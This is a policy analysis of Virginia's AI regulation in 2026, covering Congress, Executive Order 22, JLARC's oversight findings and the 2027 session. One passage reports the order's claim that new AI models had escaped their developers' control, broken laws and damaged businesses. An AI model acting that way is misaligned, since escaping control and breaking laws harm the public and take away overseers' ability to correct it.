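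By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members were more willing than before to regulate AI development but might not move quickly.

The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on December 7, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Matsui, who co-sponsors a bill to repeal the executive order, will also face a more sympathetic House. But Trump could veto a repeal, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

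Congress is therefore unlikely to settle the matter before Virginia's next session. A federal standard could set minimum protections and let Virginia add its own rules, or it could set a single national rule that might invalidate a law the state had just passed.

### Executive Order 22

In February, Spanberger's spokesperson said the governor wanted AI bills to account for federal threats to broadband money. Seven months later, Spanberger made a different argument in her own executive order.

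The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) created a "rapid-response" AI Task Force and an AI Policy Planning Unit to support it. *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority Autonomous AI* (Tsipursky, 2026) dates the order to September 18. The governor's stated reasons were that companies were building AI into devices and software in ways customers could not control or avoid, that developers were using people's data without permission, including health information and data about children, and that AI could take people's jobs.

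She was equally concerned about the most advanced models. Executive Order 22 cites companies' own reports of foreign actors trying to use AI to build biological weapons or spy on critical infrastructure. It also says that new models had escaped their developers' control, broken laws and damaged other businesses. Virginia's 2026 bills had mostly dealt with narrower problems, such as a child's attachment to a chatbot or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment.

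Governor Spanberger wrote that the federal government "has not met the moment" and that "in the absence of federal leadership, states must do more". She did not mention the broadband money or Trump's order when explaining why Virginia needed the task force. In February, Hayes had also thought the federal government lacked a plan, but he still held bills back, while Spanberger now treated the lack of a plan as a reason to act.

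Executive Order 22 is still much weaker than the bills Hayes's committee postponed. A governor can direct state agencies, but it takes a statute to make a chatbot company report suicide attempts or to give parents a right to sue. The order may have carried less federal risk than a bill would have, because a task force places no burden on AI companies until the state acts on its advice.

The task force could make progress on jobs sooner. Tsipursky lists workforce displacement among the task force's subjects, and Feggans's HB 310 had failed in February after officials found that counting the state jobs changed by AI would require more money. The governor could ask agencies for a simpler count without a new law, but the work would still need funding. Tsipursky also wanted the task force to consider how much an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, should be allowed to do before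 a human has to approve it. None of the main 2026 bills had addressed that question in general terms.

The first and longer part of Executive Order 22 concerns data centres, which house the computers that run AI. It directs developers to deal openly with local communities, protect air and water, pay their share of energy costs, support clean power and create good jobs. The state's Chief Energy Officer must publish a toolkit for local governments within 120 days, with model questions for developers and advice on agreements that benefit the community. If the order took effect when Spanberger signed it, the toolkit is due in mid-January, around the start of the 2027 session.

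Section 8(b) would mostly leave data centres to the states, so the part about them is less likely than a chatbot law to conflict with Trump's proposal to Congress.

Spanberger also wanted Congress to act. Executive Order 22 argues that when companies themselves ask for federal regulation, "the federal government must act", and Henrico Citizen's *Spanberger presses Congress for AI guardrails as states forge ahead* reports that she took the case to Congress. Asking for a federal law while preparing state ones is risky because Congress could pass a bill like the June draft, which would have set a national framework and suspended some state laws. Virginia might then lose the power to add its own guardrails to the federal ones.

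### JLARC's findings and the 2027 session

On October 13, JLARC presented its recommendations on AI. It found that the state government had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks, according to Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*.

The finding weakens the case for Hayes's original HB 797, which relied on VITA, the state's IT agency, to judge whether verifiers' plans kept AI risks acceptable. VITA had not yet given the state guidance on assessing such risks. The General Assembly's decision to study the plan first looks better after JLARC's report than it did in March, even if the executive order partly motivated it.

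Virginia could also respond to JLARC's criticism by writing clearer rules for state agencies, at little risk from the federal government. Such rules would not bind AI companies, and section 8(b) would leave a state's own use of AI to the state. But the rules would not help the parents and patients who supported the 2026 bills, because their complaints were about private companies.

The report also called for more expertise in writing AI laws. Two of the 2026 bills had faults that lawyers with more technical help could have fixed quickly. SB 796 required companies to show notices but set no penalty for small companies that ignored the rule, and Salim's insurance bill defined AI as an academic field.

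On the day JLARC presented its recommendations, Kutner reported Hayes's prediction that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Several legislators from Southwest Virginia told Dickens that they also expected the General Assembly to act. Their agreement matters because the region is largely rural, and the argument for caution in February was about money for places with poor internet and mobile service.

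It is less certain what Virginia legislators will pass. Henrico Citizen's *Va. General Assembly embraces flexible approach for AI regulation* describes the legislature's preference for flexibility ahead of the session. JCOTS took a similar approach in the autumn, when it approved priorities for chatbot rules and guiding principles on age checks but did not endorse a bill on either.

Flexible rules suit a technology that changes quickly, since a law that named particular products in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. But flexible rules can also leave a company unsure what it has to do. SB 796, for example, did not define the "reasonable" steps a company should take against emotional dependence. A flexible law would need a regulator with the expertise to explain it, and that expertise is in short supply.

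Sponsors may also have to reintroduce their bills in January, since a bill continued from 2026 needed a committee vote by November 16 to remain under consideration. This may matter little for SB 796, because JCOTS's chatbot study recommends different rules from the ones the Senate passed.

The new bills could face the same three tests in Hayes's committee. The budget test may be harder to meet in 2027 if legislators follow JLARC's advice and pay for more expertise. On the broadband test, the committee will have seen a year of missed federal deadlines but may still have no notice specifying which AI laws would put Virginia's money at risk.
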